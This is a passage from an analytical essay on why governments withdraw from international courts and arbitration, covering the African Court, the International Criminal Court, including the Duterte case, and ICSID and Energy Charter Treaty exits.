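Tardzenyuy argues that rulers accept outside judges only until the judges threaten their hold on power. The cases from Rwanda, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia support this, because the applicants included the government's opponents. One of them, Soro, was a declared candidate in an election six months away. Tanzania fits less well, because most of its applicants were prisoners with no political following. But its government was also cracking down on human rights lawyers, including one who had challenged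 the election rules at the court in Arusha.

But this theory does not easily explain why some states stayed. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have all come under military rule since 2020, and all three still had declarations at the end of 2025. Burkina Faso and Mali had also lost cases that required them to change national laws. Those cases may have done less damage to relations with the court because they concerned press offences and family law rather than a rival's chance of taking office. Ravn and colleagues' study leaves out the remaining states, so it cannot show whether the theory accounts for them.

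It is also odd that governments left a court they could so easily ignore. The court's own report for 2022 showed that governments had complied with fewer than 10% of its decisions. Presumably the expected loss, L in the rule a × L > B + R, came less from obeying orders than from the hearings and findings themselves, which gave opponents a public platform. Rwanda said almost as much. A government that revoked its declaration also gave up few benefits of membership (B), and after a year it had removed nearly all its exposure to new cases (a).

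### Did the court overreach?

The governments said they withdrew because the court had exceeded its mandate. Camara largely agrees in *Jurisdictional Restraint*, arguing that the judges turned an international court into a court of appeal over national ones. They overturned domestic judgments in three Tanzanian criminal cases, and in two of these, he says, the prisoners had not cited a human rights treaty that bound Tanzania. The judges answered that the rights at issue were in the African Charter, whether or not the applicants had named it. Camara also doubts that hostility to democracy can explain the withdrawals, since the same governments keep drafting and joining human rights treaties.

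The argument is strongest for Benin. International courts normally require applicants to try the national courts first, and Ajavon had not gone to Benin's constitutional court. The African Court excused him because it thought he had little chance of success at home. Yet Adjolohoun notes that, two months earlier, the constitutional court had struck down part of the law that set up the special court.

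Adjolohoun criticises the election order more harshly. The judges took more than three months to decide an urgent request, then, 30 days before polling, suspended a vote for over five million people on behalf of one applicant. Because the court holds only four sessions a year, suspending the election until final judgment could have postponed it indefinitely.

Even so, he rejects the claim that the Kodeih case was outside the court's remit, since a commercial dispute can also involve the right to appeal and the right to property. He criticises the judges for issuing an order before checking whether the case was admissible, because Kodeih still had remedies to pursue in Benin.

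Judicial overreach is a poor explanation for Rwanda's withdrawal. Rwanda complained mainly about who was suing, and it left before the court had ruled on Ingabire's conviction, although Camara writes that the withdrawing states cited the court's expanding jurisdiction. Côte d'Ivoire's government had tolerated a considerable intrusion, an order to rewrite its electoral law, and withdrew only when the judges protected a presidential candidate.

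### Weak design

Adjolohoun puts much of the blame for the withdrawals on how governments set up the court. Its judgments are final, and it will reconsider one only if new evidence appears. A government that thinks the judges have made a serious mistake cannot appeal, so it may see withdrawal as its only remedy. He had expected the African Commission to act as a buffer by filtering politically explosive cases and bringing some in its own name, but it rarely did. Other governments did little to deter defiance. The African Union's executive council even barred the court from naming disobedient states in its annual report, and no member significantly opposed the ban.

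This helps explain why states expressed their discontent by leaving, but not why five left and seven stayed, since all twelve faced the same court under the same rules. An appeals chamber might have kept Benin, which had specific legal complaints, and perhaps Tanzania. It probably would not have satisfied Rwanda, which objected to certain people being able to sue at all.

Adjolohoun and Tardzenyuy also disagree about the remedy. Adjolohoun would add an appeals chamber, make the judges full-time and send election disputes through the commission first. He considers abolishing the optional declaration unrealistic for now. Tardzenyuy calls abolition the most direct solution, though also the most ambitious. Abolition would need the agreement of governments, most of which have never made the declaration and five of which have withdrawn it.

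## Withdrawals from the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague can send a head of government to prison, whereas the African Court can order a government to pay compensation or change a law. Burundi and the Philippines left the ICC after its prosecutor began looking into killings by their security forces, long before judges could have convicted anyone. Other governments gave notice that they would leave but then decided to stay.

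### What the court can do to individuals

The ICC tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and can imprison them for life. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, gives presidents and ministers no immunity. The court can generally act only if the crime took place in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one, unless the UN Security Council refers the matter to it. The court has no police, so it depends on governments to make arrests.

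A case usually begins with a preliminary examination, in which the prosecutor decides whether there is a reasonable basis for an investigation. If neither a member state nor the Security Council has asked for an investigation, the prosecutor also needs the judges' permission to open one. Arrest warrants, the confirmation of charges and the trial come later.

The ICC tries individuals, so it seldom finds a state at fault, although it can rule that a member failed in its duty to cooperate. But the people who decide whether a country stays in the court may be the same people it would put on trial.

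Under Article 127 of the statute, a member leaves by writing to the UN Secretary-General, and its exit takes effect one year after the letter arrives. The state keeps the obligations it incurred as a member, including unpaid contributions, and must continue cooperating with investigations that began before it left. Its exit also may not "prejudice in any way the continued consideration of any matter" that was already before the court. According to the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), one purpose of the one-year wait is to stop a state from leaving at once when it discovers that the court is looking into crimes there.

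### Burundi

In April 2015 Burundi's president, Pierre Nkurunziza, announced that he would run for a third term. Protests broke out, and the security forces and the ruling party's youth wing killed, tortured and abducted opponents. The ICC's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, opened a preliminary examination a year later. In October 2016 Burundi's parliament voted by a large majority to leave the court, and the government gave notice on 27 October.

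Bensouda asked for permission to investigate in September 2017, during the notice year, and the judges granted it on 25 October, two days before Burundi's exit took effect. They kept the decision secret until 9 November to protect victims and witnesses. They estimated that the violence had killed at least 1,200 people, and held that Burundi's obligations under their decision would continue after it left.

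Burundi's withdrawal from the court did not prevent the investigation. But the government refused to cooperate, and President Nkurunziza died in 2020 without facing charges. A government that controls its own police can protect its leaders from arrest whether or not it is a member of the court.

### The Philippines

Rodrigo Duterte won the Philippine presidency in 2016 after promising to kill criminals. Police and unidentified gunmen then killed thousands of drug suspects. On 8 February 2018, ICC prosecutor Fatou Bensouda announced a preliminary examination of the killings. The government gave notice of withdrawal from the court 37 days later, on 17 March. ICC judges later found a "direct relationship" between the examination and the withdrawal.

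Duterte declared that the withdrawal took effect immediately. He also claimed that the Rome Statute had never bound the Philippines, because nobody had published it in the country's official gazette. But the withdrawal took effect only a year after the notice, as Article 127 requires.

Bensouda did not ask to open an investigation until May 2021, and the judges approved it in September, two and a half years after the Philippines had left. They limited it to killings between 1 November 2011, when the country joined, and 16 March 2019, its last day as a member. Duterte stayed in office until June 2022, so leaving put more than three years of his presidency outside the court's jurisdiction.

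Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., had campaigned alongside Duterte's daughter and at first refused to help the court, but Duterte lost this protection because the two families fell out. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested him on his return from Hong Kong, and the government handed him over to the ICC on 12 March. It said it was responding to a request through Interpol, the international police organisation, and continued to deny that the court had jurisdiction.

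### Can the court act after a state has left?

Duterte's lawyers argued that the judges had authorised the investigation too late, in September 2021. They said in effect that Article 12 of the statute lets the court exercise its jurisdiction if the state concerned "is" a party, and the Philippines was no longer one by then.

On 22 April 2026 the ICC's appeals judges accepted that, as a general rule, a state must be a member when the court exercises its jurisdiction. But Article 127 preserves the court's power over any matter already "under consideration" when a withdrawal takes effect, and a majority of the judges held that a preliminary examination is such a matter. One of the five, Gocha Lordkipanidze, dissented on this point.

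The defence also argued that the one-year notice period gave the prosecutor enough protection, since she could have sought an investigation within it, as she had in Burundi. The judges replied that the prosecutor has to apply for an investigation once she finds a reasonable basis for one, and that an examination may continue after the year ends. They presented this as a balance, because a state's right to leave would mean little if the court could exercise its power indefinitely.

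The Rome Statute sets no deadline for a preliminary examination, and the Philippine one lasted more than three years, two of them after the country had left. A state that leaves during an examination may therefore wait a long time to learn whether the court will act.

A state is much better protected if it completes its notice year before the prosecutor opens an examination. The court then generally loses the power to try even crimes committed during the state's membership, unless the Security Council intervenes. The judges in the Burundi case had taken a stricter view, that the court's power over such crimes had no time limit as such. In the rule a × L > B + R, a is the share of the expected loss that leaving removes. Under the 2026 judgment, a stays low for a government that leaves in response to an examination and rises for one that leaves before an examination opens.

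### Duterte's trial

The day after the appeal ruling, another panel of judges unanimously confirmed three charges of crimes against humanity, according to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026). Lawyers for Duterte, who is 81, said he was too frail to take a full part in his defence. A panel of medical experts found him fit to stand trial, and the court agreed.

The trial opened on 30 November 2026, and Duterte pleaded not guilty. The charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders from his time as mayor of Davao City and as president, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026). Prosecutors call these a sample. Philippine police have acknowledged more than 6,000 deaths in the anti-drug campaign, while human rights groups put the figure as high as 30,000. The defence says there was no state-wide policy of killing.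 According to Interaksyon's *Duterte denies crimes against humanity charges at ICC trial* (2026), no verdict is expected before 2028, about ten years after the Philippines gave notice of its withdrawal.

### South Africa and parliamentary consent

South Africa's dispute with the ICC was over a visit by Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, whom the court wanted for genocide in Darfur. He attended an African Union summit in Johannesburg in June 2015, and the government let him fly home although a South African judge had ordered it to keep him in the country. The Supreme Court of Appeal ruled in March 2016 that the failure to arrest him was unlawful. That October the government gave notice of withdrawal, saying that the duty to arrest visiting leaders hampered its work as a peacemaker.

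The main opposition party, the Democratic Alliance, sued. On 22 February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria held that the notice was unconstitutional and ordered the government to revoke it. South Africa's constitution requires parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the country, so the judges reasoned that the government also needed parliament's approval before giving notice to leave. The government revoked the notice on 7 March.

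The ruling allowed the government to withdraw with parliament's consent. President Jacob Zuma's party had a comfortable majority in parliament and could have voted to leave. His government introduced a withdrawal bill, but parliament never passed it, and a later government withdrew the bill in 2023. The need for consent seems to have mattered mainly because it slowed the government down and forced it to defend its decision in public.

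Requiring parliamentary consent achieved little elsewhere. The parliaments of Burundi and Hungary voted for withdrawal. In the Philippines, senators asked the Supreme Court to rule that Duterte could not leave without the Senate's consent, but the court decided the case only in 2021, two years after the exit, and dismissed it as moot. The requirement can stop a withdrawal only if judges enforce it within the one-year notice period and parliament is not eager to leave.

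### The Gambia and the African Union's plan

The Gambia gave notice of its withdrawal in November 2016. Its information minister called the ICC the "International Caucasian Court" and accused it of ignoring Western war crimes. The court's prosecutor, Bensouda, was a Gambian who had been justice minister under the president, Yahya Jammeh. Jammeh lost an election three weeks after the notice and went into exile in January 2017. His successor, Adama Barrow, cancelled the withdrawal on 10 February.

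After three African governments gave notice within a few weeks, many observers expected a mass departure. Most of the court's investigations had been in Africa, and African leaders had complained for years that it singled them out. On 31 January 2017 the African Union's summit adopted a "withdrawal strategy", but the document was not binding, set no date, and dealt largely with reforming the court. Nigeria and Senegal were among the governments that objected. Within five weeks, South Africa and the Gambia had both cancelled their notices, and Burundi was the only African state to leave that year.

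Zimbabwe could shut down the Southern African tribunal because its neighbours only had to leave the judges' seats unfilled. The African Union had no such power over the ICC, which also has members in Europe, Latin America and Asia. Each African government had to give its own notice of withdrawal, and those whose leaders faced no investigation had little to gain. Some also valued the court, which Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali had all asked to investigate crimes on their territory, where they were fighting rebels.

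### Hungary

No Hungarian official was under investigation when Hungary decided to leave. In November 2024 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, promptly invited him to visit. Netanyahu arrived on 3 April 2025, and the Hungarian government announced its withdrawal the same day. Parliament approved it in May, and Hungary gave notice on 2 June 2025 that it would leave on 2 June 2026.

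Hungary was still a member of the court during Netanyahu's visit and had a duty to arrest him. In July 2025, after Hungary had given notice of its withdrawal, ICC judges found that it had broken this duty. Orbán did not need to leave the court to protect Netanyahu, since he had already hosted him without serious consequences. Leaving would have made later visits lawful, and it showed support for Israel and for the American government, which was imposing sanctions on the court.

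Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026, seven weeks before the exit was due. The new government under Péter Magyar reversed the decision to leave (Human Rights Watch, *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC*, 2026). Sereg reported on 6 June that Hungary was remaining a member, so Netanyahu or Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, could face arrest there (*Netanjahut és Putyint is letartóztathatják hazánkban, ha teljes jogú tagok maradunk*, 2026).

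In both Hungary and the Gambia, an election happened to fall within the notice year. The Philippines had no presidential election until three years after its exit. By then a new government could return only by joining again, a much bigger step than cancelling a withdrawal notice, and Marcos did not do so.

### Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger

On 22 September 2025 the military governments of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced that they were leaving the ICC "with immediate effect", and called it an instrument of neo-colonial repression. Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, a withdrawal takes effect no earlier than one year after the UN Secretary-General receives written notice. None of the three could therefore have lawfully left before 22 September 2026, and the announcement alone does not establish that they have left since. They had also claimed an immediate exit from the West African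 bloc ECOWAS in January 2024, but that exit took effect a year later.

The ICC has been investigating crimes in Mali since 2013, at the request of an earlier government, but it has convicted only members of jihadist groups. The current rulers have reason to worry that it will turn to the army. UN investigators concluded that Malian troops and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the town of Moura in 2022. Human rights researchers have accused Burkina Faso's army of executing more than 220 villagers in one day in 2024.

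Under the Duterte ruling, Mali's withdrawal would not end the court's investigation there. Burkina Faso and Niger have more to gain from leaving, because the prosecutor had not announced an examination of either country when they declared their withdrawal.

At the end of 2025, all three governments still let their citizens sue them at the African Court. Their rejection of the ICC may therefore have more to do with the threat of prison for individual officers than with a general objection to foreign judges.

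### Venezuela

Bensouda opened preliminary examinations of Venezuela and the Philippines on the same day in February 2018. Venezuela stayed in the court for another eight years. Its president, Nicolás Maduro, signed an agreement to work with the prosecutor's office when the examination became a full investigation in 2021.

Venezuela's National Assembly voted to withdraw in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Venezuela announces withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026). The foreign minister announced on 24 July 2026 that the government had notified the UN, so the exit should take effect in July 2027. Reuters' *Venezuela notifies UN of withdrawal from ICC, alleging ‘bias’* (2026) reports that he accused the court of "geographical bias" against Africa and Latin America. Maduro had lost power by then, but the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, had been his vice-president, and the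 court's investigation covers members of the armed forces and other officials. The investigation can continue because it began well before the notice.

### Were the leavers under scrutiny?

| State | Notice or announcement | The court's interest at the time | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | October 2016 | Examination of killings by state forces | Left in October 2017 |
| South Africa | October 2016 | Failure to arrest al-Bashir | Member; notice revoked |
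| The Gambia | November 2016 | No public examination | Member; notice revoked |
| Philippines | March 2018 | Examination of drug-war killings | Left in March 2019 |
| Hungary | June 2025 | Warrant for an ally | Member; decision reversed |
| Mali | September 2025 (announcement) | Investigation, with convictions only of jihadists | Exit not established |
| Burkina Faso and Niger | September 2025 (announcement) | No public examination | Exit not established |
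| Venezuela | July 2026 | Investigation of officials | Member until July 2027 unless it reverses |

Burundi and the Philippines, the only states to complete their exit by 2019, both left while the prosecutor was examining their own forces. The three states that started to leave but turned back faced no such examination. This suggests that leaders who fear prison are more determined to leave, but Burundi and the Philippines also had no change of government or timely court ruling to stop them. With so few cases, the two explanations are hard to separate.

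Fear of prosecution could also make leaders withdraw when doing so is bad for their country. In the rule, a few officials personally bear the expected loss (L), while the country as a whole gives up the benefits of membership (B) and suffers most of the damage to its reputation (R). In 2018 Duterte could also reasonably have hoped that leaving would end the matter, since the appeals judges did not settle the effect of a preliminary examination until eight years later.

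Yet many governments under scrutiny have stayed. Colombia stayed through a preliminary examination from 2004 to 2021, and Britain stayed while the prosecutor examined its soldiers' conduct in Iraq from 2014 to 2020. Kenya had the strongest reason to leave, because its president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and his deputy, William Ruto, both faced charges. Its parliament voted to withdraw in 2013, but the government never gave notice, so Kenya remained a member. Prosecutors dropped the case against Kenyatta in 2014, blaming Kenya's lack of cooperation and pressure on witnesses, and judges ended Ruto's trial in 2016 for lack of evidence.

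## Withdrawals from investment arbitration

Investment arbitrators can order a government to pay an investor billions of dollars, and the investor can then try to seize the government's property in other countries. Four states have left the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body that is the main institution for these cases. Bolivia gave notice in 2007, Ecuador in 2009, Venezuela in 2012 and Honduras in 2024. Investors kept suing the first three for years because the promises they relied on were in other agreements that the exits did not affect. Ecuador and Honduras have since rejoined.

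UNCTAD's *Update on investor–State arbitrations* (2026) counts 1,463 known cases under investment treaties by the end of 2025, 56 of them filed that year.

### How a claim arises

The dispute between Honduras and Próspera, an American company, is unusually large, but it shows how a claim typically comes about. In 2004 Honduras signed a free trade agreement, CAFTA-DR, with the United States, the Dominican Republic and other Central American countries. Each government promised fair treatment to investors from the others and compensation if it expropriated them. Each also offered to arbitrate if an investor accused it of breaking those promises. A government can make the same offer in a national law or a contract, and Honduras had done both.

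In 2013 Honduras passed a law allowing special economic zones with their own civil law and administration. Próspera set one up on the island of Roatán and signed a contract with the government that it says guaranteed the zone's legal status for 50 years. Xiomara Castro later won the presidency after promising to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the law in April 2022.

An investor in this position usually has to notify the government of the dispute and allow some months for talks. If the talks fail, it files a request for arbitration. Schreuer (2010), in *Denunciation of the ICSID Convention and Consent to Arbitration*, explains that the treaty clause is only an offer to arbitrate, which the investor accepts by filing the request or by an earlier letter. Acceptance creates the arbitration agreement, and after that neither side can withdraw its consent. Próspera filed in December 2022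 and claimed up to $10.8 billion, about two thirds of Honduras's annual budget according to Bretton Woods Project's *Honduras threatens ICSID withdrawal over $11 billion ‘neo-colonial’ special economic zone claim*.

The investor and the government normally appoint one arbitrator each and agree on a third. The three decide whether they have jurisdiction, whether the state broke its promises and how much it owes. A government that loses at ICSID cannot appeal, but it can ask a separate committee to annul the award on any of five narrow grounds, such as corruption of an arbitrator. Every member state must enforce the payment as if its own courts had ordered it.

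### Leaving ICSID and ending the treaties

An ICSID tribunal can hear a case only if the state is a member of the ICSID Convention and has consented to arbitrate. Leaving the convention ends the membership but not the consent, which is in the state's investment treaties, laws and contracts. Many of these let the investor choose another forum, most often arbitration under rules written by UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission. An award made under those rules is less secure for the investor, because national courts at the place of arbitration can set it aside and courts elsewhere can refuse to enforce it on limited grounds, including public policy.

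The official text in ICSID's *Chapter X* makes a denunciation effective six months after the World Bank receives the notice (Article 71). Under Article 72, the notice does not affect obligations "arising out of consent" given before the bank received it. Nobody doubts that this protects pending cases. Lawyers disagree about an investor who has not yet filed, and Tietje, Nowrot and Wackernagel, in *Once and Forever?*, set out three readings:

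- The investor must have accepted the state's offer before the notice arrived.
- The investor can accept until the six months are over.
- The investor can accept for as long as the investment treaty lasts, since the state consented when it signed that treaty.

Schreuer defends the strictest reading, arguing that an offer nobody has accepted is not consent. Most tribunals that heard claims against Venezuela instead let investors file during the six months after its notice of withdrawal. In *Blue Bank*, the arbitrators reasoned that cutting investors off on the day of the notice would make the exit immediate, contrary to Article 71. But in *Fábrica de Vidrios*, another tribunal dismissed a claim filed a few days before the deadline, and a committee later declined to annul that decision. A Bolivian case might have tested the broadest reading, but the parties settled before the tribunal ruled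 on it.

A government that wants to leave arbitration altogether also has to end its investment treaties, and most of them have sunset clauses, which protect existing investments for years after a treaty ends. If companies already in the country account for 80% of the losses the government expects over the next decade, a ten-year clause means that leaving avoids at most 20% of those losses, so *a* is at most 0.2 in the rule *a* × *L* > *B* + *R*. Leaving only ICSID may save the government even less.

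### Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela

Bolivia had never lost an ICSID case when it gave notice on 2 May 2007 that it was leaving. Only one case against it had ended. A subsidiary of the American firm Bechtel had claimed $50 million after mass protests over water prices forced it out of Cochabamba, then dropped the claim in return for 30 cents (Müller and Ghiotto, 2026, *Impacts of Investment Arbitration Lawsuits against States in Latin America*). A second case, brought by the Chilean mining company Quiborax, was pending. President Evo Morales complained of the "legal, media and diplomatic pressure" that multinationals put on governments. His officials later added that ICSID favoured companies, heard matters of public interest in secret and allowed no proper appeal. Morales was also nationalising large parts of the economy, so he had good reason to expect more claims.

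Bolivia continued to face investors' claims after it gave notice that it was leaving ICSID. The owner of a nationalised telephone company filed a case there five months and ten days after the notice, and Bolivia settled for about $100 million. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Life after ICSID*, Bolivia also paid an energy company $357 million to settle a case that ICSID had registered more than two years after the withdrawal took effect. Quiborax won about $50 million in 2015. Other investors sued under UNCITRAL rules, relying on treaties with sunset clauses of 15 to 20 years.

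Ecuador withdrew in stages. In late 2007, while it was raising its share of oil companies' windfall profits, it told ICSID that it would no longer accept cases about energy and mining. Its 2008 constitution barred the state from submitting to international arbitration in commercial disputes with private parties. Congress voted to leave ICSID on 12 June 2009, as Crowell & Moring's *Ecuador Moves Closer To Its Withdrawal From World Bank Arbitration* (2009) reports, and the exit took effect the following January. Ecuador's biggest defeat came after the exit, in a case that dated from 2006. In 2012 an ICSID tribunal ordered it to pay the American oil company Occidental about $1.8 billion, later reduced to about $1 billion.

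In 2017 President Rafael Correa ended Ecuador's last 16 investment treaties, after an official audit concluded that such treaties had not brought in more investment. The Transnational Institute (2025), which campaigns against investment arbitration, calculates that the sunset clauses in those treaties expire only between 2027 and 2033.

Ecuador reversed Correa's exit from ICSID after his political camp lost power. Guillermo Lasso, a conservative banker, became president in May 2021 and had the convention signed within a month. According to Hamilton and Jijon's *The Return of Investment Protections* (2021), he wanted foreign investment and a trade deal with Mexico, which required ICSID membership. About three weeks before the signing, ICSID had decided that Ecuador owed the oil company Perenco $412 million, according to CEPR's *New Ecuadorian Government Teams Up with Powerful International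 Lobbies* (2021), a hostile account of the return. Lasso's government promised to pay and rejoined anyway, which counts against the theory that defeat drives governments away. But in a referendum in April 2024, voters refused to lift the constitutional ban on arbitration.

Of the countries that have left ICSID, Venezuela best fits the idea that states leave after losing a case. Around New Year 2012, arbitrators at the International Chamber of Commerce, a separate institution, awarded ExxonMobil about $900 million for oil projects that Venezuela had nationalised. A week later, President Hugo Chávez said his country would not recognise any ICSID decision in ExxonMobil's parallel case, and Venezuela gave notice of withdrawal on 24 January. Yet Venezuela also had many other claims pending, and Chávez had talked about leaving since 2007. Leaving did not stop the largest of those claims, which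 ConocoPhillips had filed in 2007, and in 2019 an ICSID tribunal ordered Venezuela to pay the company $8.4 billion.

White & Case's *Honduras ICSID Denunciation and Implications for Foreign Investors* (2024) counts the claims against the three states since they denounced the convention:

| State | Notice | Claims since then, to 2024 | Of these, at ICSID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 2 May 2007 | At least 20 | 5 |
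| Ecuador | 6 July 2009 | At least 16 | 2 |
| Venezuela | 24 January 2012 | At least 37 | 15 |

Investors therefore took 51 of the 73 cases elsewhere, mostly to tribunals under UNCITRAL rules, though a few of Venezuela's went through a separate ICSID procedure open to non-members. White & Case is a law firm that represents investors, including Próspera, and has an interest in presenting exit as futile. Its figures include claims that investors rushed to file during the notice period, and they don't show how many claims these states would have faced as members. They do show that leaving ICSID did not end the lawsuits.

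### Honduras

Honduras had faced almost no claims before 2023. It threatened to leave ICSID that May and gave notice on 24 February 2024. By then it had ten pending ICSID cases, nine of them filed since Castro's election, according to HSF Kramer's *Honduras Denounces the ICSID Convention* (2024). None of the ten had produced an award, so Honduras was reacting to being sued rather than to a ruling against it.

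The government's stated complaint was that ICSID should never have registered Próspera's claim, because the company had not tried the Honduran courts first, according to a spokesperson quoted in Impakter's *Honduras Withdraws From ICSID Amid Investment Dispute*. The convention lets a member make this a condition of its consent, and Honduras argued that it had done so in its 1980s law adopting the convention. But it had never told ICSID of the condition or relied on it in earlier cases. Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* reports that the tribunal rejected the argument on 26 February 2025.

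Honduras had already ceased to be a member on 25 August 2024. The exit did not affect Próspera's case. It did set a deadline for other investors, and the Philippine port operator ICTSI was one of those that filed before it passed, according to InsiderPH's *Razon's ICTSI files arbitration vs Honduras as country exits investor protection treaty* (2024).

The claim shrank for other reasons. In Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), the full statement of its case, the company asked the tribunal to restore its rights in the zone or else award it $1.63 billion. Its experts estimated that the business would have been worth $1.69 billion if Honduras had kept its word, and subtracted the $63.7 million they thought it was still worth. Critics of the system still cite the original figure. Simson (2026), in *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras*, reports that the company would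 prefer the two sides "to put aside their differences". Honduras wanted the tribunal to rule on its objections to jurisdiction before hearing the rest of the case. The arbitrators refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), partly because most of the objections, if upheld, would have ended only some of the claims.

Nasry Asfura of the conservative National Party became president of Honduras in January 2026 and signed the convention again on 6 March. According to ICSID (2026), he said that rejoining "does not weaken the country; it strengthens it", because investors want predictable rules. Honduras ratified the convention on 17 July, and its membership took effect on 16 August, according to *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (Mason, 2026). The country had been out of the convention for just under two years.

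IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) sets out the objection that a poor and indebted country has made itself easier to sue. Membership alone does not let investors sue, since they still need the state's consent. But Honduras never withdrew its consent in treaties such as CAFTA-DR, so rejoining reopens ICSID to the investors they cover. In October 2026, Honduras defeated a $460 million claim by JLL Capital, one of the ICSID cases pending when it left, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Honduras obtiene fallo favorable en Ciadi y evita pagar US$460 millones* (2026).

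### The Energy Charter Treaty

Rich countries also leave investment treaties. European governments, Japan and the former Soviet republics negotiated the Energy Charter Treaty in the early 1990s, largely to protect Western investment in Eastern oil, gas and electricity. A member can leave on one year's notice, but the treaty keeps protecting existing investments in that country for another 20 years.

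Italy gave notice at the end of 2014 that it would leave the Energy Charter Treaty, and its exit took effect on 1 January 2016. It said it wanted to save the membership fee, but it had also just cut its payments to solar power producers. At least one investor had already sued, though no tribunal had yet ruled against Italy under the treaty. Around the time of its exit, Italy banned new oil and gas projects close to its coast. Rockhopper, a British company that had planned to drill in the Adriatic, was still able to sue in 2017 because the treaty's sunset clause protects investments made before the exit until 2036. Rockhopper won about €190 million in 2022, but an ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators. By then Italy had spent eight years defending itself.

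France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023. Luxembourg, Slovenia, Portugal, Spain, Britain and the Netherlands followed over the next year and a half, and the European Union itself left in June 2025. According to Enyo Law's *What ICSID 2025 statistics mean for investors and states*, the treaty's share of cases fell from 14% in 2024 to 5% in 2025. The firm gives several reasons besides the exits, including court rulings against arbitration between EU investors and EU states.

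Most of these governments said they were leaving because the treaty protected coal, oil and gas and so made climate policy more expensive. In 2021, for example, the German power company RWE claimed €1.4 billion from the Netherlands over a law phasing out coal-fired power stations, although it later dropped the case. In 2022 the treaty's members negotiated a revised text that would have let them end protection for fossil fuels, but existing fossil fuel investments in Europe would have stayed protected for another ten years. Several governments decided that this was too slow.

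Defeats in arbitration may not be the reason governments left the Energy Charter Treaty. Spain promised generous subsidies to wind and solar producers, then cut them between 2010 and 2014. Investors brought about fifty claims under the treaty, and from 2017 onwards they won most of those that tribunals decided. Yet Spain remained a member until April 2025, sixteen months longer than France, which had faced very few claims.

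In 2025 Spain had still not paid more than twenty awards against it, worth well over €1 billion in total. It argues that EU law forbids payment, and in March 2025 the European Commission agreed that paying one of the awards would be unlawful state aid. Leaving the treaty does not cancel these debts, and the investors have pursued Spanish assets through courts in the United States, Britain and Australia.

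The order of the exits therefore fits climate policy and coordination within the EU much better than it fits past losses. Spain's defeats were a poor argument for leaving on climate grounds, because most of its creditors had invested in wind and solar power. The climate argument rested instead on governments' worry about the cost of future claims when they closed mines and power stations. This cost is part of L, the expected loss, even for a country that may never have lost a case.

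The long sunset clause reduces the benefit of withdrawing, and in June 2024 the EU and nearly all its members declared that the clause does not apply between them. Arbitrators had usually rejected similar arguments based on EU law. Investors from outside the EU, such as Swiss and Japanese companies, can still rely on the clause until 2045 against the last EU states to leave.

### Argentina stayed

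In January 2002, during a financial collapse, Argentina ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and froze the prices that foreign-owned utilities could charge. The utilities sued. Of the 25 claims that investors brought against Latin American and Caribbean states in 2003, 20 were against Argentina. Müller and Ghiotto count 33 cases against it that have ended in an award, of which investors won 26. For more than twenty years no country had more claims against it, according to Ghiotto and Müller (2025), yet Argentina has never left ICSID and has more investment treaties in force than any other country in its region.

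Argentina's governments under Néstor and Cristina Kirchner were hardly friendlier to foreign investors than Correa's, so ideology alone does not explain why some countries left and others stayed. Argentina delayed payment instead of leaving. It repeatedly applied to annul awards, and for years it refused to pay investors unless they first took their awards to Argentine courts. In 2012 the United States suspended Argentina's trade preferences over two unpaid awards, and in 2013 Argentina settled five cases by giving the investors bonds worth less than it owed them.

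Leaving would have achieved little by comparison. The damage to investors dated from 2002, the claims were soon pending and the treaties had sunset clauses. By the time Argentina understood how much the crisis might cost it in arbitration, the benefit of leaving was already close to zero for those losses. The same was true for Honduras in the Próspera case, yet Honduras left. My explanation of the difference would be guesswork if it rested on these two countries alone, but the five most-sued states in the region fit it too. Venezuela and Ecuador left ICSID, Argentina and Peru stayed, and Mexico, which had been defending claims under the North American trade agreement since the 1990s, joined in 2018. The number of claims against a state therefore does not determine whether it leaves.

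### How claims change treaty policy

Exits from ICSID are too rare for much statistical study, so researchers have focused more on the thousands of investment treaties. In *When the Claim Hits* (2013), Lauge Poulsen and Emma Aisbett used data on treaty signings and interviews with officials to study when developing countries became wary of signing them. They found that governments often ignored the risk of being sued until an investor sued them, and then signed treaties more slowly. Claims against other countries had far less effect, though they provided much the same information about the risk. Poulsen and Aisbett attribute this to the well-known tendency to neglect unlikely but damaging events until one has experienced them. The interviews matter because a government can also sign fewer treaties when it already has one with every important partner.

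Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson found in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (2018) that states that had been sued were more likely to renegotiate. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (2019), which they wrote with Tomer Broude, compared old and renegotiated treaties and found that states exposed to claims tended to make changes that preserved more of their freedom to regulate. Most governments, then, usually respond to a lawsuit with a more cautious treaty rather than an exit. Tuuli-Anna Huikuri's *Constraints and Incentives in the Investment Regime* (2023) adds that a government's bargaining power affects whether it can get the reform it wants, since the other side has to agree to new terms but cannot prevent a termination.

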